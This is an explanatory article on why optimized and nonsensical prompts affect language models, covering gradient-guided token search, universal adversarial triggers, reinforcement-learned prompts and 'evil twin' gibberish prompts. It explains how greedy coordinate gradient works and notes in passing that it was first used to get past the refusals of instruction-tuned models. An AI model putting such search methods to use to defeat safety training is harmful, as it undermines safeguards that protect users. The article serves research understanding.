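# Optimized, soft and nonsensical prompts: what they show about how prompts affect language models

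## What does it mean to call a prompt a condition and not a message?

A language model is a program that continues text. A prompt is the text it is given to continue, and the continuation serves as the model's answer. Most prompts are plain requests, such as "Describe the star formation process." In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) used a computer search to find another string, "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", that draws similar answers.

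A reader can pick out "stars" and perhaps guess at "production" and "effect", but the string is not a request in any human language. People usually assume that a prompt works because the model uses its meaning. If a string with so little meaning has much the same effect, that assumption may be wrong, possibly for readable prompts too. A common alternative is to call the prompt a condition on a prediction. This is true of every prompt in one sense of "condition" and explains nothing, but in other senses it is a claim that experiments can test.

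### How a prompt enters a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Each token enters the network as an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector). The network transforms these vectors layer by layer. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a mechanism called attention lets each position use information from the positions before it. The network then outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

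The probability of a whole continuation is therefore a product of next-token probabilities. For a continuation made of tokens c₁ to cₙ:

P(continuation | prompt) = P(c₁ | prompt) × P(c₂ | prompt, c₁) × … × P(cₙ | prompt, c₁, …, cₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Everything to the right of it is the condition, and everything to the left is what the model predicts.

Developers first train a base model only to predict the next token of existing text, so it has had no special training in treating a prompt as a request. Most then train it further to answer requests, which produces an instruction-tuned model. The garbled string about stars comes from a search on Vicuna, which is instruction-tuned.

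A hard prompt consists of ordinary tokens from the vocabulary. Because the network computes with vectors, researchers can also train a short sequence of vectors directly and place it before the input. This sequence is called a soft prompt, and its vectors need not match any token. An optimized prompt is a hard or soft prompt found by a search that scores candidates by their effect on the model's output. The model is usually frozen during the search, which means its weights, the numbers set by training, do not change. A gibberish prompt is a hard prompt that affects a model but is meaningless to people.

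All of these stand to the right of the bar in a conditional probability, so every prompt is a condition by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) formally defines the state of the system as the sequence of tokens so far. Either a user or the model adds the next token, and the model then predicts from the longer sequence by the same rule either way. Researchers disagree about why a given condition has the effect it does, and they give three main answers.

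### The message view

On the message view, a prompt works because the model uses the prompt's meaning. The fullest statement of this view, *The meaning of prompts and the prompts of meaning* (Thellefsen, Dewi and Sørensen, 2025), comes from semiotics, the theory of signs. It applies the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's scheme, in which a sign stands for an object and produces an interpretation. The sign is the prompt string, the object is what the user intends together with the subject matter, and the interpretation is the model's processing and output. Communication succeeds when the interpreter grasps the intended meaning. This requires a shared field of discourse and relevant background on both sides, which the user draws from experience and the model from statistical associations learned in training.

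Thellefsen and colleagues grant that the model has no conscious understanding and that its interpretation is statistical pattern matching. The message view therefore needs only the claim that a prompt affects the output through its content, which is weaker than claiming that the model is conscious. Their test of success is a harder problem for the view, because it relies on the user's judgement of the output. A user who receives a good account of star formation will be satisfied whether the prompt produced it through its content or in some other way.

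In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, the linguists Šekrst and Karlić (2026) similarly treat prompts as directives, the class of speech acts that includes requests and commands. They compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. Among prompts that set a task, the share that named the action fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. Users increasingly pasted in a text and left the model to work out that they wanted it translated or corrected. The share also fell in opening messages alone (from 67.6% to 55.4%), so longer conversations do not explain all of the decline. Šekrst and Karlić conclude that users have come to treat the system as able to infer implied meaning.

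This is good evidence about how people write prompts, at least in conversations they chose to share publicly, but weak evidence about models. A user who pastes in a song after requesting a translation implies a second request, but the pasted song is also a strong statistical sign that a translation comes next.

### The evidence view

On the evidence view, a prompt works by indicating what kind of training text it belongs to, and so what is likely to follow. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued for something close to this in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, based on work with GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI. They proposed that worked examples in a prompt mostly locate a task the model has already learned, whereas the usual explanation at the time was that the model learned the task from the examples. GPT-3 approximates how people write, so the writer of a prompt should ask what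 text would naturally have the desired continuation. The model's probabilities cover all the ways any person might continue the text, not only the way its author intended.

Their main example is translation. After "Translate French to English:" and a French sentence, GPT-3 often produced another French sentence. The instruction is clear, but one French sentence can easily be followed by another. Starting a new line after the sentence or putting it in quotation marks makes English more likely. The most reliable layouts make anything other than a translation unlikely, for instance "French:", the sentence, and then "English:" on the next line. With no examples, this layout scored 33.3 on the larger of two GPT-3 versions on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. A prompt in OpenAI's original style with ten examples scored 27.9. The smaller version did not show the same advantage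 (23.5 against 25.1), and the comparison covers only one task. Adding one example to the bare layout lowered the larger version's score to 27.6. The outputs suggested that GPT-3 was continuing the example as if it were part of the same story.

The pseudonymous writer janus turned this into a general account of base models in the essay *Simulators* (2022). The essay distinguishes the simulator, the trained model, from the simulacra, the characters and processes that appear in the text it generates. It compares the simulator to the laws of physics. When a person gets an exam question wrong, we attribute the mistake to the person, not to the laws of physics that govern them. Similarly, a base model is a rule for continuing text, and the prompt sets the starting conditions. Given a question, the model may produce an answer, more questions or the next scene of a story, because its training rewards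 realistic continuations rather than true ones. The argument is conceptual and applies most directly to models trained only on prediction.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, put the evidence view into mathematics. Written as a sum over possible sources s of the text, their central equation is:

P(continuation | prompt) = Σₛ P(continuation | s, prompt) × P(s | prompt)

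A source might be an encyclopedia entry, an exam paper or a forum thread. The prediction is an average of what each source would produce, weighted by the probability of that source given the prompt. (Xie and colleagues call a source a "concept" and write the average as an integral.) By Bayes' rule, a source gets more weight if it is more common in the training text or if the prompt is more probable under it.

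Xie and colleagues give the example of a prompt that states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. The prompt contains no request, but its lines share a pattern with biographies, where a nationality tends to follow a name. It is still unnatural, since real biographies do not jump from "German" to another person's name. Xie and colleagues proved, for an idealized kind of training text, that with enough examples the weight settles on the right source despite such jumps, provided that the examples do more to distinguish that source from the others than the jumps do to obscure it. An improbable prompt can thus still be informative, and the same may be true of gibberish. When they trained small networks on synthetic text of this kind, the hidden sources were crucial to the networks' ability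 to learn from examples in a prompt.

How far real models follow the formula is still open. The proof assumes a model that matches its training text exactly. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026) drops that assumption and shows that an ideal predictor's uncertainty about the type of task shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. However, its transformer is simplified to average over the examples instead of weighing them, and its tasks are numerical. *AutoElicit* (2024), by contrast, reports evidence that language models violate the martingale property, which roughly means that a Bayesian learner's forecast should not drift on average when the learner receives its own predictions as new data. The evidence view still holds in a looser form, in which a prompt shifts the model towards some kinds of text without following Bayes' rule exactly. The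 theorems also concern prompts made of worked examples, and the string about stars contains none.

### The control view

On the control view, a prompt works by putting the network into a useful internal state, whatever its words mean or indicate. The name comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system. Bhargava and colleagues took passages from Wikipedia and searched for prompts of at most ten tokens that, placed before a passage, would make a chosen token the model's top prediction. They succeeded at least 97% of the time when the chosen token was the one that actually came next, and at least 85% of the time when it was one of the 75 tokens the model already ranked highest. Prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely. Soatto and colleagues had earlier restricted their analysis to meaningful sentences, a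 restriction that Bhargava and colleagues deliberately dropped.

These results show how strongly a short string can affect a model's output, but they do not explain why. In this theory, the "state" is the sequence of tokens, not the activity inside the network, so someone who holds the evidence view can accept all these results. The same is true of *When control meets large language models* (2026), which describes prompting as open-loop control, where the input is fixed in advance without feedback.

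Studies of a network's activations, the vectors it computes at each layer, offer more direct evidence about the control view. In activation steering, researchers edit these vectors while the model runs. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, proved that under certain conditions, editing the vector of one existing token gives an attention head (one unit of the attention mechanism) exactly the output that an added prompt token would have given it. The proof covers a single layer with the other vectors held fixed, and they leave open whether the equivalence holds for a whole model. In their experiments on four models and five tasks, a brief edit, sometimes at a single token, often kept much of the effect of editing throughout. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) fits one map from the activations under one ordinary instruction to those under another, and suggests that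 changing the instruction may amount to a fairly simple transformation.

So at least part of what a prompt does inside a network can be reproduced without words. When a prompt does contain words, they may still contribute to its effect. Any prompt that affects the output works through internal states, just as any remark that changes a person's mind works through the brain. The control view is a distinct claim only if it adds that the prompt's content, and its links to training text, play no part in explaining the prompt's effect.

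### What each view predicts

| Test | Message view | Evidence view | Control view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The effect survives, since the content is the same | The effect survives if the new wording suggests the same kind of text | The effect survives only if the new wording happens to produce a similar internal state |
| Loss of readable meaning | The effect disappears | The effect can survive if the remaining tokens still point to a kind of text | The effect can survive without any such pointer |
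| Dependence on training text | General: the model must have learned the language | Specific: the effect depends on which texts contain such tokens and what follows them there | Indirect: training matters only through the weights it produced |
| Transfer to another model | Good, wherever the model has learned the language | Good between models with similar training text | Poor, unless the networks are closely related |

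These are tendencies, not strict deductions. The translation case fits the evidence view best on paraphrase, because different wordings of the same request gave different results. A defender of the message view can answer that GPT-3 was poor at following instructions and that the better layouts were clearer. Two models tuned from the same base model share both their training text and most of their weights, so a prompt that transfers between them does not favour the evidence view over the control view.

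For most everyday prompts, all three views can be true together. In the training text, a clear request for an explanation of star formation often comes just before such an explanation, so the request is also evidence about what follows. Instruction tuning strengthens this link because it consists largely of requests followed by suitable answers. To use that evidence, a model may well have to represent what the request means, which it can do only in its internal states. Some authors combine the views openly. Reynolds and McDonell write about both locating tasks and communicating an intention to the model. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, call prompts "semantic conditions" on a fixed model. In their account, the meaning of an instruction changes how the model interprets its input and which information it brings forward, which steers the output.

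A well-written request is therefore a poor test case, because its content, the evidence it provides and its internal effect all favor the same response. The views can be told apart when a prompt loses its readable meaning but keeps its effect, or when it consists of vectors that never occurred in any text.

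## How does a computer search find prompts that no person would write?

Developers train a network by changing its weights in many small steps, each of which slightly lowers the loss. The loss measures how far the output is from the desired one, for example as the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer. A search for a hard prompt can't take such small steps and has to jump from one token to another. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has only 50,000 embeddings, and a vector slightly away from the embedding for "film" belongs to no token.

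A ten-token prompt allows about 500,000 single-token changes (ten positions times 50,000 possible tokens). Testing them all takes a lot of computation, because the model has to run again for each one, usually on a whole batch of examples. Many searches therefore use the gradient to guess which changes are worth testing.

### Swapping tokens with the gradient

The gradient at a position in the prompt has one number for each number in the embedding there. It gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that part of the embedding increased slightly. One forward pass through the frozen model (from input to loss) and one backward pass (from loss back to input) are enough to compute it. The search can then estimate what would happen if a new token replaced the current one:

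predicted change in loss = (new embedding − current embedding) · gradient

The dot means that matching numbers are multiplied and the results added. Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, that the current token's embedding was (1, 0) and that the gradient was (−2, 1). Three candidate tokens would score as follows:

| Candidate | Candidate minus current | Predicted change in loss |
|---|---|---|
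| (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 × (−2) + 0 × 1 = −2 |
| (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−1) × (−2) + (−1) × 1 = +1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = +1 |

Only (2, 0) should lower the loss, so the search would test it first. The formula assumes, however, that the loss keeps changing at the same rate all the way from one token to the other. This is reasonable for a tiny step, but a token swap is a large one, and the true loss at (2, 0) could turn out higher than before. The search therefore uses the formula only to draw up a shortlist:

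1. Run the model on a batch of examples with the current prompt, and compute the gradient at one position.
2. Score every token in the vocabulary with the formula.
3. Put each of the best-scoring tokens into the prompt in turn, and run the model to measure the true loss.
4. Keep the best prompt, then repeat with another position or another batch.

No step checks whether the string is grammatical or makes sense. Readability affects the search only if it happens to lower the loss.

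### From altered news stories to reusable prompts

The gradient estimate comes from work on making classifiers fail. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used it to choose single characters to change in news stories. One story described a South African township celebrating "in a mood of optimism", and a classifier gave it a 57% probability of being world news. Changing "mood" to "mooP" made the classifier give it a 95% probability of being science and technology news.

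Each of those changes was specific to one story. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a string that would cause the same error on any input. They started with a filler, such as "the" repeated several times, and swapped tokens as described above, using the gradient averaged over a batch of examples. One test used classifiers that label a second sentence as following from a first, contradicting it or doing neither. Putting the word "nobody" before the second sentence cut accuracy on the "follows" examples from about 90% to under 1% in all three classifiers, including one that the search had not used.

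This happened because "nobody" had the strongest statistical association with the label "contradiction" in the training data. Wallace and colleagues also took strongly associated words straight from the data, without a search. One of these, "no", cut one classifier's accuracy on the same examples to 2.3%. This fits the evidence view well, since the word is a sign of which label usually follows. But the classifiers had been trained only on this task, so the result does not directly apply to language models.

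The search may also have contributed less than these figures suggest. In a later test on the same dataset, *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) compared searched words with random ones. The searched word "mars" lowered accuracy on the "follows" examples from 91.0% to 0.1%, but the random word "sisters" lowered it to 0.6%. When a classifier is this fragile, even a random word can make it fail, so measuring the search's contribution requires a comparison with random strings.

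In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used the same kind of search to find prompts that help a model do a task. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, two masked language models, which fill in a blank instead of continuing a text. To classify a film review, they gave the model the review, a few searched tokens and a blank, and checked whether it favored a word linked to positive reviews or one linked to negative reviews. The best tokens for RoBERTa were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". RoBERTa classified 91.4% of the test reviews correctly with searched tokens, compared with 85.2% with the hand-written "this movie was". For BERT, the figures were 82.3% and 63.2%.

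Part of this gain may come from the answer words rather than the prompt. The hand-written version allowed only "fantastic" and "terrible" as answers, whereas AutoPrompt chose its own answer words and could use several for each label. Using three words per label instead of one raised accuracy by about 10 points for RoBERTa and 5 for BERT. This increase is larger than AutoPrompt's whole lead over the hand-written prompt with RoBERTa, but much smaller than its lead with BERT.

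A second experiment avoids this problem because each answer is a fixed name or word. Shin and colleagues tested BERT on 41 kinds of fact, such as which instrument a musician plays. Its top answer was right 43.3% of the time with searched prompts, 31.1% with hand-written ones and 34.1% with the best single prompts from an earlier method that mined and paraphrased text. They kept proper nouns and the answers in the training facts out of the prompts, so that a prompt could not contain common answers. The search still had an advantage over hand-written prompts because it could learn from up to 1,000 example facts of each kind. They also found that when the examples were unbalanced, searched prompts often just made the most common answer more likely.

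Hand-written prompts were competitive with the search's prompts when the relation was easy to express, as with "was born in". The search did especially well when the relation was harder to express. For the position that an athlete plays, the hand-written prompt was a vague sentence about playing "in" some position, and the search found "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive". This string is ungrammatical, but most of its words are about sport. A person who wrote "baseman, striker or defender" might have done better than the original hand-written prompt, so the search's advantage here may be partly due to a poor human prompt.

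The most widely used descendant of these methods is greedy coordinate gradient, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. It shortlists tokens for every position in the prompt, then builds a batch of new prompts, each made by replacing the token at a random position with one from that position's shortlist. It runs the model on all of them and keeps the one with the lowest loss. It was first used to get past the refusals of instruction-tuned models. Melamed and colleagues built on the method to find their garbled request about star formation.

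### Searching without gradients

Computing a gradient requires access to a model's weights, which companies often do not share. Two later searches require only the model's outputs, and they find strange prompts in quite different ways.

In *RLPrompt*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched for prompts using reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. They attached a small trainable network to a frozen language model and used the two together to generate prompts of two or five tokens. They then tested each prompt on a second frozen model, and the reward depended on how well that model did the task. Because prompts cannot change smoothly, training adjusted the weights of the small network instead, gradually making rewarding prompts more probable. For classification, the reward was the gap between the probability of the right label and that of the most probable wrong label,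 with a larger multiplier when the right label was more probable. This discouraged prompts that pushed the model towards one label whatever the input.

In tests of RoBERTa-large on seven sets of reviews and news stories, with 16 training examples per class, five-token prompts from RLPrompt averaged 75.8% accuracy. Worked examples averaged 72.2%, trained soft prompts 69.2% and hand-written prompts 68.6%. AutoPrompt, which had beaten hand-written prompts when it had plenty of data, averaged only 56.7%. The choice of hand-written prompt again mattered. On one set of film reviews, "It was" scored 82.8%, but a full written instruction scored 89.0%, much closer to RLPrompt's 92.5%.

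The prompts also transferred between models, which is harder to explain on the control view. Deng and colleagues searched for two-token sentiment prompts on several sizes of RoBERTa and of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that continues text. On RoBERTa-large, prompts found on the medium GPT-2 scored 90.5%, and prompts found on RoBERTa-large itself scored 90.7%. The two models have different designs and weights, so a string that merely exploited a quirk of one should not have done so well on the other.

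However, some prompts transferred better than others. On the large GPT-2, prompts found using that same model scored 88.1%, those found on RoBERTa-large scored 78.8%, and those found on the smallest RoBERTa scored only 59.8%, when guessing would give about 50%. In general, prompts transferred better from small models to large ones than from large to small.

Some of the transfer probably comes from ordinary words. Searches on different models repeatedly found "absolutely", "totally" and "downright" for sentiment, and "News" and "Reports" for sorting news stories. "Absolutely" on its own, placed between a review and the blank, scored 91.7% on RoBERTa-large. It is a natural word to find just before a strong opinion, as the evidence view would predict, but it is not an instruction to classify anything. Other successes are harder to interpret, such as the string "imentariesariesaryary", which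 reached about 80% on news stories, roughly the average for five-token prompts on that task.

*Evolving Prompts In-Context* (Wang, Hu and Bing, 2025) introduces PromptQuine, a method that starts from readable text and only deletes tokens. It makes copies of a prompt consisting of worked examples, removes one to four tokens at random from a copy, and scores the result on a small set of labelled cases. It then uses the better versions to make the next generation. After up to 10,000 attempts, it tests the leading prompts again on a larger set, because a prompt can do well on a few cases by luck.

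On six classification tasks with Llama 3 8B Instruct, an instruction-tuned model from Meta, pruning raised average accuracy from 69.6% to 77.5% for prompts with one example per class, and from 72.0% to 81.3% for prompts with four. RLPrompt, whose short prompts contained no worked examples, scored 67.5% on the same tasks, below the unpruned prompts. Its gibberish had beaten worked examples on RoBERTa-large, an older model, but on a different set of tasks.

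In an earlier pilot, Wang and colleagues pruned words from a popular instruction that asks a model to reason step by step to be sure of the right answer. On a set of arithmetic problems, an older OpenAI model scored 81.5% with the original instruction and 86.7% with the pruned version, "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer". The pruned version is ungrammatical, but a person can still follow it.

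The pruned examples are stranger to read, but they too keep useful pieces of the original, and many keep the words for the possible answers. Deleting those words lowered accuracy slightly on average, and deleting the whole answer part of each example usually lowered it much more. The method's results also depend on the prompt it starts from. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, final accuracy ranged from 60.8% to 75.1% after small changes to the original prompt's layout.

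### Does gibberish win because it works best?

It is tempting to conclude from these results that language models respond best to gibberish. A rough count suggests another reason why searches end there. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of ten-token strings is:

50,000¹⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷

Suppose that about 100 tokens could plausibly come next at each point in ordinary text. There are then 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, plausible ten-token strings, so only about one in 10²⁷ of all possible ten-token strings is readable. The real figure could be some way off, but readable strings would still be a tiny fraction of the total.

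Suppose that one readable string in ten works, but only one gibberish string in 10²⁰ does. There would then be 10¹⁹ working readable prompts and about 10²⁷ working gibberish ones, a hundred million times as many. A search that ignores readability would almost always find a gibberish prompt, even though a readable string picked at random would be far more likely to work than a gibberish one.

Real searches follow gradients or rewards from a particular starting point rather than picking strings at random, so the count explains why gibberish is the expected result but doesn't give its exact probability. The count does fit the results of repeated searches. Wallace and colleagues found that restarts from different strings ended with similar losses, which they took as a sign that many effective triggers exist. Wang and colleagues found that deleting tokens in a different order led to different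 final prompts, some much better than others. These searches find a good prompt near where they happen to look, but it may not be the best one.

The best string may still be gibberish, because a few of the 10⁴⁷ strings will probably fit a given model and set of test cases unusually well, and nearly all of the strings are unreadable. But a few extreme cases would not mean that models respond better to gibberish in general. It is more useful to ask how much performance a search loses when it is limited to readable prompts.

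### What searches for readable prompts achieve

Some searches add a penalty for unnatural text to the loss. *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (2022) separately weights success at the task and the probability of the prompt as ordinary language. Its prompts tend to use words from the subject of the task, and may also offset a model's bias towards certain answers. Melamed and colleagues tried a similar penalty and got prompts with fewer strange tokens, but these matched the effect of the original request less well.

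Deng and colleagues found a larger drop in performance when they restricted the search to more probable wording. They searched for prompts that would make the largest GPT-2 rewrite negative restaurant and shop reviews as positive ones, and positive ones as negative. The score, out of 100, combined whether each rewrite kept the content, had the right tone and was fluent. Prompts from an unrestricted search, such as "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either", scored about 61 on average. They then limited the search to the 20 tokens that a GPT-2 model rated most probable at each position. This reduced the prompts' perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, from about 254,000 to 82, but the average score fell to about 47.

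The restricted search chose each token from a short list of likely ones, which made its prompts fluent but not relevant to the task. For example, it found "I love my life (", which is readable but doesn't mention a rewrite. A human prompt in plain English, which introduced the review as "some text" and then announced a more positive or more negative rewrite, scored 62.3, about the same as the best gibberish prompt at 62.8. Two other human prompts scored 50.5 and 47.4. A very good readable prompt therefore existed, but the restricted search failed to find it.

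Requiring readable text can weaken an attack much less. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) searched for more natural-looking phrases to use on the sentence-comparison task where "nobody" did so much damage. These phrases still brought accuracy close to zero on two of the three kinds of example. On the third, where the second sentence contradicts the first, accuracy fell to 26.8%, compared with 23.0% for unrestricted triggers. This was an easy test, though, because even random words can badly disrupt such classifiers.

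Another approach is to have a language model write the candidates, so that they are in ordinary language from the start. In *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023), a model receives the current prompt and some of the errors made with it, then writes a criticism of the prompt. The model edits the prompt to address the criticism, and the search keeps the versions that score best. The criticism serves as the gradient because it indicates how to change the prompt next.

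The pruning experiments also tested Promptbreeder, a related method that evolves written instructions. Its readable prompts averaged 75.8% on the six classification tasks, compared with 67.5% for RLPrompt's gibberish and 77.5% for the gibberish left after pruning single examples. Pruned prompts with four examples per class averaged 81.3%, but they had more material to start from.

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that the usual search produces gibberish because it solves an incomplete problem. It looks for a prompt q that makes a chosen answer a as probable as possible, and so it considers only P(a | q). Bayes' rule gives the probability that a prompt lies behind an answer:

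P(q | a) ∝ P(a | q) × P(q)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(q) is the probability of the prompt as ordinary text. A search that leaves out P(q) treats all 10⁴⁷ ten-token strings as equally likely in advance. If P(q) is included, the search favors the tiny fraction of strings that are readable, unless a gibberish string makes the answer probable enough to outweigh its low P(q).

Their method samples prompts from this distribution instead of searching for a single best prompt. It starts with a question written by a reverse model, which is trained to produce a question from an answer. At each step it proposes to replace, insert or delete tokens, then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that favors prompts with a high value of P(a | q) × P(q). They tested it on 371 general-knowledge questions with a Llama model that has only about a billion weights. For the answer "Sebastian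 Vettel", it produced "who the most professional racing driver is in the current century", while greedy coordinate gradient produced a string that included "Batman Shots" and "Trading driver".

A language model judged the sampled question the most plausible of four candidates in 329 of the 371 cases. This is weak evidence of how well the questions worked, because the judge's instructions told it to consider naturalness and foreign characters. The probability of the answer is a better measure. The sampled questions made the answer slightly less probable than the original human questions did, while those from the unrestricted search often made it far more probable. Gibberish can do better than a readable question when the only goal is to raise the probability of one fixed answer. That is an easier task than classifying reviews, where the same prompt has to produce different answers for different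 inputs.

Nando Tezoh and colleagues also varied where the searches began. Greedy coordinate gradient with the P(q) term still produced mostly gibberish when it started from random tokens. When it started from a question generated by the reverse model, it came close to the sampling method in fluency and the probability of the answer. Without the P(q) term, starting from the reverse model's question made the prompts more fluent, but still much less fluent than human questions.

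## Can a nonsensical string replace a readable prompt?

It is harder for a gibberish string to replace a whole request than to push a classifier towards one label, because the string has to lead to the same range of answers as the request, with about the same probabilities. Melamed and colleagues searched for strings that could do this, and the garbled request about star formation is one they found. They named the strings "evil twins", twins because they work like the original prompt and evil because people can't read them.

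### Measuring whether two prompts have the same effect

A prompt gives every possible answer some probability. Two prompts have exactly the same effect on a model if they give every answer the same probability, and KL divergence measures how far they are from that. With p* for the original prompt, p for a candidate and d for an answer, the definition is:

KL(p* ‖ p) = average of [log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p)] over answers d generated from p*

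The result is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. Nobody can average over every possible answer, so Melamed and colleagues had the model generate 100 answers to the original prompt, d₁ to d₁₀₀, and averaged over those:

estimated KL = (1/100) × Σᵢ [log P(dᵢ | p*) − log P(dᵢ | p)]

The first term is the same whichever candidate the search tries, so the search can ignore it. Minimizing the estimate then amounts to finding the prompt p that maximizes:

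Σᵢ log P(dᵢ | p)

The search looks for the prompt that makes the 100 answers most probable, an approach statisticians call maximum likelihood. It requires only the answers, not the original prompt. Melamed and colleagues ran it with greedy coordinate gradient.

The star formation string has a divergence of 4.4. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a typical answer to the original prompt is about 80 times less probable after the string than after the prompt itself (e⁴·⁴ ≈ 81). An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so in a 100-token answer each token would be only about 4% less probable on average. A divergence of 16 would make each token about 15% less probable.

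The measure counts any change in the wording of the answers as a difference, even if a user would find the new answers just as good. It also checks only the answers that the original prompt produces. If a string led to those answers half the time and to nonsense the other half, each of the usual answers would be half as probable, and the divergence would be only log 2, or about 0.7.

Melamed and colleagues describe the twins as "provably" similar in effect, partly because of Pinsker's inequality. It states that the probability of any set of answers under two prompts can differ by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence between the prompts. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the theorem is informative only when the divergence is below 2. Most of the twins have divergences above 2, so the evidence for their similarity comes from the measured divergences and the replies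 they produce.

### One hundred prompts and their twins

The main experiment used 100 prompts drawn at random from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, and the model was Vicuna-7B. For comparison, Melamed and colleagues showed GPT-4 the answers and asked it for five prompts that could have produced them. They picked one of the five at random, measured its divergence, and then used it as the starting point for a search. These are some of the results (□ marks a character that does not display):

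| Original prompt | GPT-4's guess | KL | Search result | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the star formation process. | What leads to the creation of new stars? | 16.3 | Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect | 4.4 |
| Name two ways to aerate soil. | How can I aerate soil in my garden? | 19.4 | Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno | 3.7 |
| Name two electrical insulators. | Which two materials are often used as electrical insulators? | 8.7 | fasst two Namen ihrererme heat Gem electaler insulators других | 3.5 |
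| Create a three-step recipe for making banana bread. | Can I have a simple recipe to make banana bread? | 15.2 | дея techniibm BY steps□ maj drei Prem banana bread Demo | 5.9 |
| I started eating healthier. | Explain how you made improvements to your eating habits. | 41.8 | Durch converные)/ made improvements to your eating habits Comment | 23.9 |

The search failed in the last row. The original prompt is a remark rather than a request, GPT-4 misread it, and the search never found a string close to it. Melamed and colleagues acknowledge that the search does not always find a good twin.

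Across the 100 prompts, the search result had a lower divergence than GPT-4's guess in 92% of cases, with ties counted as half. This is less impressive than it seems, because the search started from that guess and looked for improvements. In at least four cases it found none and returned GPT-4's sentence unchanged, such as "Calculate 7 multiplied by 5." When the search started from arbitrary tokens, it beat GPT-4's guess in only 54% of cases and lost to the search with a readable start in 90%. Much of the twins' success therefore depends on starting from GPT-4's plain English sentence.

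GPT-4 also had a harder task than the search. It wrote its guesses in one go, without learning how well any of them scored, while the search tested candidate after candidate against the actual loss. The luck of the draw mattered too. Three of GPT-4's guesses for the star formation prompt had these divergences:

| Readable guess | KL |
|---|---|
| What is the star formation process? | 0.7 |
| Describe the process by which a star is formed. | 13.2 |
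| What leads to the creation of new stars? | 16.3 |

The first guess is much closer to the original than the gibberish string is, scoring 0.7 compared with 4.4, where lower is closer. The well-known comparison is between the string's 4.4 and 16.3, the score of the worst of the three guesses.

The second guess means almost the same as the original prompt, yet it scored far worse than the gibberish. One likely reason is that answers often repeat the wording of the question. A prompt containing the phrase "star formation process" makes an answer that begins with that phrase more probable than a paraphrase would. This fits the evidence view better than a simple message view, on which a paraphrase should have the same effect. But a user might well find a differently worded answer equally good, so the result may reflect the strictness of the measure more than a real difference in what the model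 does.

### How much of the original meaning is left?

The soil and banana bread examples suggest that a twin can beat a readable guess by keeping a detail the guess leaves out. The original soil prompt asks for two ways to aerate soil. GPT-4's guess omits the number, so the response could list more or fewer. The twin contains "aerate soil", "ways" and "két", which is Hungarian for "two". The banana bread guess leaves out the three steps, and the twin contains "steps" and "drei", German for "three". Another of GPT-4's soil guesses did ask for two methods, and its divergence was 11.4, compared with 19.4 for the guess without the number.

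The phrases "aerate soil" and "banana bread" could simply be left over from GPT-4's guesses, but the number words could not. Searches from arbitrary tokens, which had no readable sentence to borrow from, also found words from the right subject:

| Original prompt | Result of a search from arbitrary tokens | KL |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate 7 times 5. | Seven jiresf□□times fünf□ aws | 8.8 |
| When were atomic weapons first used? | Cuandoństw XIV □ □ вітёп nuclearęż использова | 7.5 |
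| Describe how the color blue relates to nature. | Blue ïleństъ color tell Naturzs | 3.8 |
| Explain what an API is. | define explaenskHow□ Api.( geen expla looked | 0.8 |

"Fünf" is German for "five", "cuando" is Spanish for "when", and "использова" is most of a Russian word for "used". A reader who knows several languages could guess the topic of many twins and sometimes the whole request. The loss depends only on the probability of the answers, not on whether the prompt has meaning. So if the search keeps finding words that fit the request, those words must be effective at making the answers probable.

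The twins are therefore weaker evidence against the message view than they first appear. They show that a prompt can work without grammar or correct spelling, and even if it mixes languages, but most of the close twins still have some content, so they don't show that a prompt can work without any. The evidence view can explain the same strings equally well, since "nuclear" next to words for "when" and "used" is a good sign of which text comes next.

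### Shuffled, damaged and tidied twins

If a twin worked only as a bag of relevant words, shuffling its tokens should hardly change its effect. Melamed and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each original prompt and of its twin, and checked which of the two changed more in its effect on the output. The results varied by model. On Pythia, a family of base models, the original was more sensitive to shuffling in all 100 pairs at every size tested. On Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, it was more sensitive in 97% of pairs. One would expect this if shuffling destroys the grammar of the original and the twin has none. But the original was more sensitive in only 25% of pairs on Mistral-7B. On Vicuna, it was more sensitive in 52% of pairs when the search for the twin started from arbitrary tokens, and in 39% when it started from GPT-4's guesses. The bag-of-words account may be roughly right for some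 models, but on Vicuna and Mistral the order of a twin's tokens matters about as much as the order of words in a sentence, or more.
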